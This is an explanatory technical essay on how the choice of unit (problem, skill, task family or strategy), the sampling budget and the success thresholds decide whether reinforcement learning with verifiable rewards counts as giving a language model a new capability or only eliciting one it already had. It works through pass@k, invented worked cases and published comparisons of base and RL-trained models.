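# How the unit of description decides whether a learned capability counts as new

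## What is being judged, and the units in which it can be judged

Large language models first learn by predicting text, which is called pretraining. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. This can greatly improve test results on mathematics and programming problems. The training may have given the model an ability it lacked, or it may have made the model show more often what it could already do, which is known as elicitation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between these explanations as still debated.

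Researchers disagree about whether a capability is new partly because they examine different things. One researcher checks whether the model now solves a particular problem that it could not solve before. Others look at a single operation inside the solutions, a whole class of similar tasks, or the method the model uses. They can therefore reach different conclusions about the same training run.

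### How the training works

The training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. It starts from a base model, which here means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, even if developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The model samples several answers to each problem, picking each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to probabilities it computes, so the answers vary. A program then checks each answer, by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests, and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An update to the model's weights makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats over many problems. The training includes no demonstrations of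 how to solve them. The resulting model is the RL model.

Hopes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) come partly from games, where systems trained by reinforcement learning to play Go and Atari found strategies that nobody had taught them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a widespread belief that RLVR will do the same for language models and let them keep improving past the abilities of their base models.

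The doubt arises because the training can only reinforce answers that the model itself has produced. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer in a group of answers to the same problem by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25, and the correct answers score about +1.7 while the wrong ones score about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same is true for any number of answers if all of them are wrong.

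Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, express the doubt as a formula. Many training objectives include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. For a single problem, the model that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If β = 0.2 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer's probability is multiplied by about 148 before rescaling. A 1% chance of answering correctly rises to about 60%, but a one-in-a-million chance rises only to about one in 7,000. A probability of exactly zero stays at zero, so this process only elicits answers the base model could already give.

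The formula treats each problem separately, though. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easy problems can change its answers to hard ones it never got right during training. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens and how far the effect extends.

The answer also affects how a developer should train the model next. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that RLVR suits a model that already produces complete solutions occasionally. A model that can carry out every step but almost never combines them may first need worked examples of the combination, or a sequence of gradually harder problems. If the model lacks the steps, Qu recommends other training to teach them, before or alongside RLVR.

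### Pass@k

The usual measure in this debate is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Let p be the probability that a single sample is correct. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one of every hundred samples on average, so that p = 0.01 and pass@1 is 1%. The chance that 256 samples all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises p to 0.5, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 rises to practically 100%. The model has become much more likely to solve the problem in a single attempt, but it could very probably already solve it within 256 attempts before training.

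Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took the metric from Kulal and colleagues and, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied an estimator that later studies adopted. They draw n ≥ k samples and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct answer, or 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simple formula gives about 44%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

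For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the mean over its problems, and very different models can have the same mean. On a benchmark of two problems, a model that always solves one and never the other has a pass@k of 50% at every k. A model that solves each of them half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is above 99%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, also use two-problem benchmarks to explain how the shape of an averaged curve depends on the success rates on individual problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) likewise focuses on which problems' results change rather than on the average.

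Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limit of what a model can solve at all. It does not measure how useful the model is, because a person using the model often cannot pick out the correct answer among the k.

### The solved set and the sampling budget

A model's solved set is the collection of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples and a stated number of tokens per sample. A problem in the RL model's solved set but not in the base model's may show a new capability.

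The comparison is close to meaningless without a budget. Li and Liu point out that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast number of token sequences, so on the strictest reading hardly anything lies beyond a base model. Yue and colleagues note that if k, the number of samples, is astronomically large, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can *practically* produce within finite limits, which they call its accessible support. They call training elicitation if it reweights behaviour inside the accessible support, and creation if it changes the accessible support itself. Which term applies always depends on the base model, the sampling method, the method of checking and the compute budget.

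The opposite error is to take a run of failures as proof of inability. As Qu says, finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. By a statistical rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. For 128 samples that is 2.3%, the threshold below which Wang and colleagues class a problem as out of reach; for 1,024 samples it is 0.3%. If the true success rate is 1%, a batch of 128 samples contains no success 28% of the time, so the same base model can solve a problem in one batch and fail to solve it in the next.

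The token allowance matters because an answer cut off before it reaches a conclusion counts as wrong. It also affects whether a comparison between models is fair. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on AIME, a mathematics competition, the RL model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, under a cap of 8,192. With an equal number of attempts, the RL model therefore produced about twice as much text.

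A usable statement of the budget is short. For their mathematics benchmarks, Yue and colleagues allow 16,384 tokens per answer and, in most cases, draw either 128 or 1,024 samples per problem. They also state the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The temperature should be reported with the budget because Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with k. More varied samples give more chances that one is right.

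### Four units

So far the unit counted has been the single problem. Three other units are possible, and the quadratic equation x² + 6x − 7 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and −7, can illustrate all four.

The **problem** is this equation and no other. Whoever judges by problem asks whether it lies in the solved set of each model.

A **skill** is an operation that one can test alone and that serves as a step in longer solutions. For example, factoring x² + 6x − 7 means rewriting it as (x + 7)(x − 1). A tester can ask for just the factors, and factoring is also a step in tasks such as simplifying a fraction or finding where a curve crosses an axis.

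A **task family** is a set of problems defined by a stated rule, such as "every quadratic with integer coefficients and real solutions" or "whatever this generator program prints". The judge draws fresh problems from the family and looks at performance across them. The exact rule matters, since "quadratics with whole-number solutions" is a different and much easier family.

A **strategy** is a general way of solving a problem, identified by how the model reaches the answer rather than by whether the answer is correct. One strategy for solving x² + 6x − 7 = 0 is completing the square, where the model moves the 7 across, adds 9 to both sides to get (x + 3)² = 16, takes square roots, and reads off x = −3 ± 4. Trying small numbers until two of them fit gives the same answers, 1 and −7, so the judge has to read the working to tell the two methods apart. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge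 in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) similarly criticize pass@k for not showing which strategies a model is using. They also distinguish single steps from compressed procedures, which combine several steps and which the model reuses across problems.

Whether an operation is a skill or a strategy depends on its role. Factoring is a skill when it is one step among several, but it could count as a strategy if the question were how the model solves quadratics in general.

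The following example of one training run uses invented figures. The benchmark has 100 quadratics, all with whole-number solutions, and the budget is 256 samples of 2,000 tokens each. The base model mostly works by trying small numbers.

| Unit | Base model | RL model | New within this budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem: each of the 100 equations | solves all 100 at least once | solves all 100 at least once | No |
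| Skill: factoring, tested alone | correct in 40% of attempts | correct in 95% of attempts | No, but more reliable |
| Task family: quadratics with integer coefficients and real solutions | solves 15% of fresh draws | solves 97% of fresh draws | Yes |
| Strategy: completing the square | appears in no sampled answer | appears in most answers | Yes |

The results in the table are consistent. Trying small numbers works on every equation in the benchmark because all the solutions there are whole numbers. It fails on x² + 6x − 5 = 0, whose solutions are −3 ± √14, and most new equations drawn from the wider family also lack whole-number solutions. If the benchmark had included such equations, the count by problem would also have shown a gain.

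A model can also solve a problem for the first time without gaining a new skill. Suppose a word problem takes five independent steps, each of which the base model gets right 20% of the time. A full solution then has probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, and 256 samples contain a success only about 8% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 80%, about a third of attempts solve the whole problem. The problem has then almost certainly entered the solved set for the first time, although the base model could already do each step some of the time.

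### Who counts what

Yue and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that current RLVR produces no fundamentally new reasoning. They mainly count problems, comparing which ones the base model and the RL model can each solve given many attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, conclude that reinforcement learning can lead a model to strategies it could not execute before. They count task families, each a set of programming problems from one generator, and look for families on which the starting model fails in every sampled attempt.

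Wang and colleagues also claim new capability, which they define by whether a model can solve a given problem, but they explain it by higher success rates on the individual operations in the solution. On their account, RLVR amplifies individual skills, and this is why it appears to create new capability at the level of the whole problem.

The wording of these claims makes them needlessly hard to compare. "Reasoning patterns" and "strategies" both suggest that someone has examined how the answers were produced, but a solved set and a pass rate over a family record only whether the answers were correct. Yue and colleagues also check the reasoning itself, including by reading a sample of the solutions, and those checks provide evidence about strategy that their count of problems does not.

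## Stating the claim: what a verdict at one level implies at another

A judge can avoid such mismatches by writing out the full claim before looking at any results. "Reinforcement learning taught the model to answer two-step search questions" is too vague to check. A full claim states the unit, the test for "can do", the sampling budget and, when the unit is a task family, the rule for turning results on single problems into a result for the family. For example, a full claim might be "Given 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the RL model answers at least 80 of these 100 questions correctly at least once, and the base model does not."

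### What counts as being able to solve a problem

The loosest common test, which defines the solved set, requires only one success within the sampling budget, so a lucky guess can pass it. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) sampled a base model 8,192 times on each of a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every problem, but random guessing among those values would have solved them all too.

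They propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. They averaged it over five kinds of mathematics problem, using test problems that differed systematically from the training problems. At τ = 0.2, the base model covered 14.9% of the problems and a model trained with GRPO covered 22.7%. At τ = 0.8, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. The base model had about two thirds of the GRPO model's coverage at the lower threshold and less than a tenth at the higher one.

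Besides their 2.3% threshold, Wang and colleagues set an upper one of 12.5%, or one correct answer in eight on average. They count a model as able to do a problem if its success rate is at least that high, and they class problems between the two thresholds as transitional. Of the problems their base models never solved in 128 samples, 22.6% reached the upper threshold after training.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, credits training with new knowledge only where the base model finishes all eight answers to a problem and gets them all wrong. Requiring it to finish excludes problems it missed only because it ran out of tokens. Eight samples still leave a lot to chance. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, by resampling or by reading the solutions, and 3.5% held up as new knowledge.

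These tests can disagree about a single problem. Suppose a base model solves it 2% of the time. At least one of 1,024 samples would almost certainly succeed, which would put the problem in the solved set. But the 2% rate is below Wang and colleagues' lower threshold, and eight samples would all fail 85% of the time.

Because the choice of thresholds matters so much, Qu recommends fixing them before training and then checking how much the result depends on them, though he offers no principled way to pick them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, says to use pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and never to switch between them without saying so.

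### From problems to a family

Three rules cover most of what people mean when they say that a model can do a family of tasks:

- Any member: the model solves at least one problem in the family.
- Set share: the model solves at least a stated fraction, such as half.
- All members: the model solves every problem.

Sun and colleagues apply the any-member rule when they search for families on which the starting model fails every attempt, because a single success would disqualify a family. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) use the all-members rule in *MathConstruct*. They took 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix with certain properties, and generated variations by changing the numbers. Under their "robust accuracy" measure, a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves the variations consistently. They reason that a person who knows the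 general solution can easily handle every variation.

As a family of problems grows, the any-member rule becomes easier to satisfy and a rule that requires every member becomes harder. A model that gets each problem right 95% of the time on the first try will get four out of four about 81% of the time, but 100 out of 100 only 0.6% of the time. Qu taught a small Gemma model two operations on strings of digits without showing it problems that combined them. The model then solved none of 150 test problems that required both, with 64 samples each. After reinforcement learning it solved about half of them, so the family looks new under the any-member rule. But before that training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems used in it at least once in 64 samples, so the family was not new when judged on those problems. If the two sets are equally hard, a draw of 150 problems would miss every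 solvable one about 64% of the time.

"At least one member is new" is a claim about problems, and it is easy to confuse with "the family is new under the any-member rule." The second claim is much stronger because it requires the base model to have solved no member of the family.

### Why regrouping problems cannot produce a new family

Suppose the base model solves every problem that the RL model solves, under the same test and budget. Then in any family of problems, the base model solves every member that the RL model solves, and perhaps others. Suppose also that the rule for passing a family never turns a pass into a fail when a model solves more problems. The base model then passes every family that the RL model passes, so no family can be new, however the judge draws the boundaries.

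All three rules above meet the condition, but a relative rule would not. If a model counted as capable in geometry only when geometry made up at least a quarter of the problems it solved, the RL model could pass by getting worse at algebra.

In practice R rarely lies entirely inside B, but the argument still limits how many families can be new. Every new family must contain at least one new problem, so if families do not overlap, there can be no more new families than new problems. Yang reports that Yue and colleagues, using up to 1,024 samples, found that the RL model alone solved 0–1% of the problems on two mathematics benchmarks. One of these, MATH-500, has 500 problems, so at most five problems are new and there can be at most five new families, however one draws the boundaries.

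Regrouping outcomes therefore never supports the verdict "no new problem, yet a new strategy". To defend that verdict, a judge has to either apply a stricter standard of reliability or examine how the models reach their answers. A stricter standard could reveal a difference because models that solve the same problems within 1,024 tries may not solve them equally often on the first try.

The converse does not hold. A new problem does not necessarily make its family new, because the base model may already have solved enough of the family's other problems.

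### Case A: no new problem, but a different way of solving

Suppose there is a family of 100 problems, each with a whole number from 1 to 50 as its answer. The base model tries one plausible-looking number on each problem separately and is right with probability 0.02. The RL model uses one general strategy for all the problems and is right with probability 0.95.

With 1,024 samples, the base model misses a given problem with probability 0.98^1024, or about one in a billion. Both models solve all 100 problems, so no problem is new, and the family isn't new under any rule. With one try per problem, the RL model gets at least 90 right about 99% of the time, while the base model gets two right on average. The family is therefore new if "can do" means getting at least 90 of the 100 right on the first try.

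With a smaller budget of 128 samples per problem, the base model would miss seven or eight of the 100 problems on average. A judge would then report those problems as new and, under the all-members rule, the family as new too, even though the base model would have solved them with more samples.

Yang's results suggest that changes as large as Case A's are rare. In Case A, the base model would fail all eight samples on about 85 of the 100 problems, so by Yang's method, roughly 81 percentage points of the gain would come from problems the base model could not solve. Across 20 released RL models, the corresponding figure was at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics test sets. All 20 started from models already trained to write out long reasoning, so other base models might gain more.

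### Case B: new problems, but the same way of solving

Suppose a family consists of ten systems of linear equations of increasing size, and both models solve them by substitution. Within 1,024 samples, the base model solves the seven smallest but makes a mistake in every attempt at the three largest. The RL model solves all ten, so three problems are new. The family is new under the "all members" rule, but not under "any member" or "at least half", because the base model already passed those.

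In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report a real result close to this. They used RL to train a model to use a search tool and tested it on 100 questions like "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", where the second search depends on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the base model solved 77 questions and the RL model solved 81. The RL model solved five questions that the base model had not and failed one that it had.

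Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of capability, which they define as at least one newly solvable problem. They also conclude that training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had. These conclusions are compatible because the first concerns problems and the second concerns strategies. Whether the family counts as new depends on how many of its 100 questions the model must solve. It is new if the threshold is 80, but not if it is 75, which the model already met before training, or 100, which it still doesn't meet afterwards.

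The gain is uncertain. If each of the six questions that only one model solved had been equally likely to be solved by either, a split of at least five to one in either direction would occur about 22% of the time. On a single attempt the RL model did slightly worse, at 33.5% against 36.3%, so a stricter reliability standard would not have helped it, unlike in case A.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to solve new problems without learning new strategies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealized model that first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then writes an answer. If the model almost never picks the strategy a problem needs, it will probably not solve the problem within the budget. Training it to pick that strategy more often brings the problem into the solved set without adding a strategy to the list.

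The table gives the verdicts for the two invented cases.

| Claim tested | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in 1,024 samples | None new (100 before, 100 after) | Three new (7 before, 10 after) |
| Family, any member solved in 1,024 samples | Not new | Not new |
| Family, at least half solved in 1,024 samples | Not new | Not new |
| Family, all members solved in 1,024 samples | Not new | New |
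| Family, at least 90% right with one try per problem | New | Depends on success rates not given |
| Strategy | New, if the base model never uses it | Not new |

### Is case A only a gain in reliability?

Someone could object that nothing in case A is new, because the base model could already produce a correct answer to every problem and training made correct answers more common. Li and Liu call this tail reweighting and warn that people easily mistake it for the creation of a capability, because benchmark scores can rise a lot. For them the key evidence is whether the base model already produces the behaviour when it is sampled more times.

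Whether case A is elicitation depends on what "the behaviour" is. The base model in case A gives the correct number, so case A is elicitation if that is the behaviour, but not if the behaviour is using the general strategy, which the base model never does.

A model's strategy and its success rate can also change independently. An RL model could adopt the general strategy but make so many arithmetic mistakes that it was still right only 2% of the time. Another could learn to test 48 of the 50 possible numbers in every answer and be right about 96% of the time without a new strategy.

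The objection does defeat any argument from success rates alone. Imagine another base model that uses the general strategy in 2% of its samples, always correctly, and fails in the rest. Its success rates would be identical to those in case A, yet training would only have made an existing strategy common. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of gain. The researchers first trained a model on worked examples of both forward and backward reasoning. The model then chose between the two at random and picked the wrong one half the time. Reinforcement learning improved its results by training it to use the strategy that suited each type of problem.

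The simplest way to tell these possibilities apart is to read the base model's correct answers. In case A there would be about 2,000 of them among the 102,400 samples. They would all show trial if the base model works by trial, or the general strategy if it occasionally uses that, so reading a few dozen would be enough.

Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each model. A language model sorted all the answers, correct or not, by strategy. In 12.7% of its answers, the RL model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that remains.

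The strategy's absence from 16 base-model samples is weaker evidence that it is new than it may seem. A strategy that the base model uses 17% of the time would be missing from 16 samples about one time in twenty. The base model also used binary search on a different question in the same study, so at most, using it on this type of question was new. Anyone who claims that a strategy is new therefore has to say whether it is new on one problem, across a family of problems, or anywhere in the model's answers.

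A judge can also change the problems so that trial stops working. If the answers in case A ranged from 1 to 5,000, trial would succeed about 0.02% of the time and solve only about 19 of the 100 problems in 1,024 samples. The general strategy should work about as well as before, so the RL model would solve problems that a base model relying on trial could not. A base model that already used the general strategy in 2% of its samples would still solve nearly all of them. Balunović and colleagues took a similar precaution with their benchmark, using a program to look for problems that brute force could solve so that they could revise or remove them.

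Finally, the judge can use a test Qu proposes, which gives the base model the first few steps of a correct solution, measures how often it completes the rest, and then repeats this with more steps. If the base model in case A finishes correctly once it has the opening step of the general strategy, it could already carry out the strategy and mainly failed to choose it. If it still fails, training probably also improved how it carries out the later steps. A long opening is weaker evidence, since it may contain most of the solution. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that a short opening such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning in a Qwen3 model. An opening like that contains no method, so where it is enough, the base model must already have had the strategies it needed.

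## Judging problem by problem

Problems are the easiest unit to count, since an automatic check settles every answer and nobody has to decide where a skill or a family begins. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Sample both models on every problem, with the same number of attempts, token limit, prompt and answer checker.
2. List the problems that only the RL model solved and, separately, those that only the base model solved.
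3. Draw fresh samples from both models on all the listed problems.
4. Read the answers to the problems that remain on either list.

The list of problems that only the RL model solved should be compared with the list that only the base model solved, because chance alone can produce differences. Suppose a tester compares a model with an exact copy of itself on 100 problems, each of which it solves 1% of the time, and draws 128 samples per problem from each copy. Each copy will solve about 72 problems, including about 20 that the other does not. A tester who kept only the first copy's list would report 20 new capabilities, even though the copies are identical. When the two lists are about equally long, chance may explain both.

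Fresh samples are necessary because a problem gets onto a list partly through luck. In this example, another 1,024 samples from each copy would almost certainly empty both lists. Resampling only the base model would be unfair, since it would shorten the RL model's list and leave the other unchanged. It would also miss listed problems that the RL model may have solved once by luck and would rarely solve again.

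### What an average leaves out

Many benchmark reports give only each model's average. The difference between the two models' totals of solved problems is the number that only the RL model solved minus the number that only the base model solved, so gains and losses cancel out.

In their study of search agents, Zhai and colleagues also gave both models 100 mathematics problems without the search tool. Each model solved 84 of them within 64 attempts, so the average was the same, but each solved three problems that the other did not. The training had included no mathematics, so these differences may be roughly what chance would produce with 64 attempts.

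A small change in an average can also come down to one problem. On a 30-problem benchmark such as AIME 2024, a drop in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, with 64 samples per problem, would mean the model solved 19 problems instead of 20. It may have lost one problem, or lost five and gained four. Neither would be good evidence that training had narrowed what the model can solve.

### Why the base model can overtake the RL model

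Yue and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) with RL versions that other groups had released. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with images.

The same pattern appeared in all three areas. The RL model led on a single attempt, but the base model caught up as k grew into the tens or hundreds and then overtook it. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Base models also overtook two RL models that were especially strong on AIME 2024 and had started nearly 30 points ahead of them.

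An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose that, in a set of 100 problems, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems, a 1% chance on each of another 15, and no chance on the last five. RL training raises the chance to 50% on the 80 easier problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the 15 harder ones. Pass@1 then rises from about 8% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from about 94% to 83%, so the RL model is much better on one attempt but solves fewer of the problems when given 256.

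Kim, Shrestha and colleagues report this pattern in real models in *RLVR vs. Distillation*. RLVR improved accuracy on the easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones, which is why pass@k did not improve. They also studied distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues had found that a distilled model beat its base model at every k they tested, but Kim and colleagues found that distillation does not always raise pass@k. They conjecture that it does only when the stronger model's answers contain knowledge the weaker one lacks.

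In the invented example, the success rate on the problems that training "lost" fell from 1% to 0.1%. With more samples, the model would solve many of them again, so a change in the set of solved problems doesn't prove that the model lost an ability or gained a new one.

Yue and colleagues also list the problems each model solved on AIME 2024 and on about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The table shows the counts from those lists beside the results for search agents.

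| Comparison | Base model solved | RL model solved | Only base model | Only RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 23 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Yue and colleagues, part of LiveCodeBench | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Zhai and colleagues, mathematics without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Zhai and colleagues, two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 1 | 5 |
| Zhai and colleagues, second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 1 | 5 |

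On AIME 2024, the base model solved four problems that the RL model did not, and the RL model solved none that the base model had not. Four problems are weak evidence that the RL model lost anything. If each had been equally likely to be solved by only one model or only the other, the same model would have solved all four one time in eight.

Yue and colleagues' results are also less uniform than their general conclusion suggests. In a separate experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems with six different RL algorithms, then tested it on MATH-500 with 256 samples per problem. The base model solved 481 of the 500 problems (96.2%), and all six RL models solved slightly more, between 96.4% and 97.4%. The GRPO model solved 486, including at least five that the base model did not, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

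Longer training reversed the small gain. The GRPO model's pass@256 on MATH-500 was 97.2% after 150 training steps, 96.0% after 300 and 95.4% after 450, while its pass@1 kept rising. On 821 competition problems held out of the training set, its pass@256 ended at 63.9%, compared with 69.1% for the base model, a net loss of 42 problems. Over the same period, pass@1 nearly tripled, from 10.2% to 28.3%. Anyone judging whether a capability is new therefore has to specify the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as well as the training run.

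Yue and colleagues tested whether the RL model falls behind at large k only because its answers vary less. They raised its temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still led at large k.

### Reading the surviving answers

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the GSM8K problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of them, and the RL model had at least one for 23.

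AIME answers are whole numbers, so a correct answer is more likely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally get right when it answered without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. They then checked the hardest of the remaining problems that each model solved. Each model had six clear cases, and they found a valid solution for five of the base model's and four of the RL model's. Lucky guesses slightly inflated both models' totals, but they do not explain why the base model solved more problems.

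Some solutions are hard to judge even when read carefully. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's correct answers in full. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model uses the right counting formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model arrives at the correct answer, 73. A judge checking only the method would accept this solution, but one who requires every line to be correct would not.

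Lucky guesses are less of a concern for programming problems, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on these problems, so guessing is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

### Giving rare successes more weight

The loss of hard problems may come partly from what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate, so raising one problem from 50% to 100% counts fifty times as much as raising another from 1% to 2%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which approximately maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate instead. On a logarithmic scale the two improvements count equally, because each doubles the rate.

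The change to the algorithm is small. GRPO divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and MaxRL divides it by their mean. If eight of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a final score of +1 under both methods. If only one is correct, its final score is about +3.9 under GRPO and +15 under MaxRL. If none is correct, the model learns nothing from the problem under either method.

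The experiments used two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and about 50,000 mathematics problems. Each model was tested on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL raised pass@k above that of both the base model and the GRPO model. GRPO's pass@k declined markedly at large k, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not have to make the curves cross. It is weaker evidence about which problems were new, because an average above the base model's shows only that gains on some problems outweighed losses on others at that k.

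The models also made about 80 attempts at each problem during training, since they went through the 50,000 problems about five times (256 problems per step for 1,000 steps) and generated 16 answers per problem each time. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 80 attempts have about a 55% chance of including at least one success, even if the success rate never improves. MaxRL can build on that success, but an evaluation with 16 samples would usually include no correct answers, and the problem would be classified as unsolved.

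### How little a run of failures proves

After n straight failures, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. This limit is the success rate at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance of happening. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The table gives the exact limits, which are lower than 3/n when n is small.

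| Samples, all wrong | Highest success rate within the 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |

With 16 samples, a problem can therefore count as newly solvable even though the base model solves it one time in six. If the RL model solves the same problem half the time, training has still made a large difference.

These limits apply to a problem chosen before anyone saw the results. Searching a whole benchmark for failures makes mistakes more likely. If a base model has a 2.3% success rate on each of 100 problems, it will fail all 128 samples on about five of them. A tester might then list those five as unsolvable, even though the model can solve them all. This is another reason to draw fresh samples for the listed problems.

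### Why unlimited sampling does not help

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary using unlimited attempts, which may seem to avoid these difficulties. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of interaction, such as searches. The boundary at T is the set of problems for which this chance is above zero as k grows without limit.

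If this definition is taken literally, hardly anything lies beyond a base model, as Li and Liu point out. A language model uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, and an exponential is never zero, so every possible token has a probability above zero. If a correct answer takes 50 tokens and each has a probability of one in a million, the whole answer has a probability of 10^−300. With unlimited attempts, the model will still produce it eventually. The boundaries of the base model and the RL model therefore both contain every problem whose solution fits within the permitted length and number of searches.

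Some sampling methods do give certain answers a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling with a value of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token can never appear. But the tester chose that value, and changing it would move the boundary without any training.

Zhai and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts per problem, with up to five searches per attempt. Across their two kinds of search question, the RL model alone solved ten problems and the base model alone solved two. If each of these 12 problems had been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the RL model solves more search questions at this budget. It does not support their further claim that the base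 model could not solve the additional problems "at any sampling budget", since 64 failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%.

A third model was trained to imitate worked examples for the same 200 training problems. On questions whose second search depends on the first, the RL model solved nine problems that the imitation model missed, and the imitation model solved one that the RL model missed. This difference is clearer than the one between the RL model and the base model, but it is a difference between two training methods, so it cannot show what the base model lacked.

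Their second limit, on the number of searches, is still useful. If a question's second search depends on the result of the first, an agent allowed only one search cannot make up for the missing one with extra attempts. Neither the base model nor the RL model improved noticeably beyond two searches, so the RL model's extra solutions did not come from longer chains of searches.

### Token limits

A token limit can cause the same difficulty in ordinary text. If a model always uses about 10,000 tokens to work through a problem and the limit is 8,192, every attempt fails, however large k is. Training that only teaches the model to write more briefly would add the problem to the set it solves.

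Yang compared 20 released RL models with the models they were trained from, at several token limits. At limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished its answers.

To check whether the base models could solve the problems in question, Yang used half of the samples to pick problems on which the RL model finished more often and scored higher than the base model at 4,000 tokens. On the other half of the samples, the base models scored 44% and the RL models 68% at that length. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80%, above the RL models' score at 4,000. For problems picked in the same way at 8,000 tokens, the extra length raised the base models from 38% to 59%, which closed most of the gap with the RL models' 65% at 8,000.

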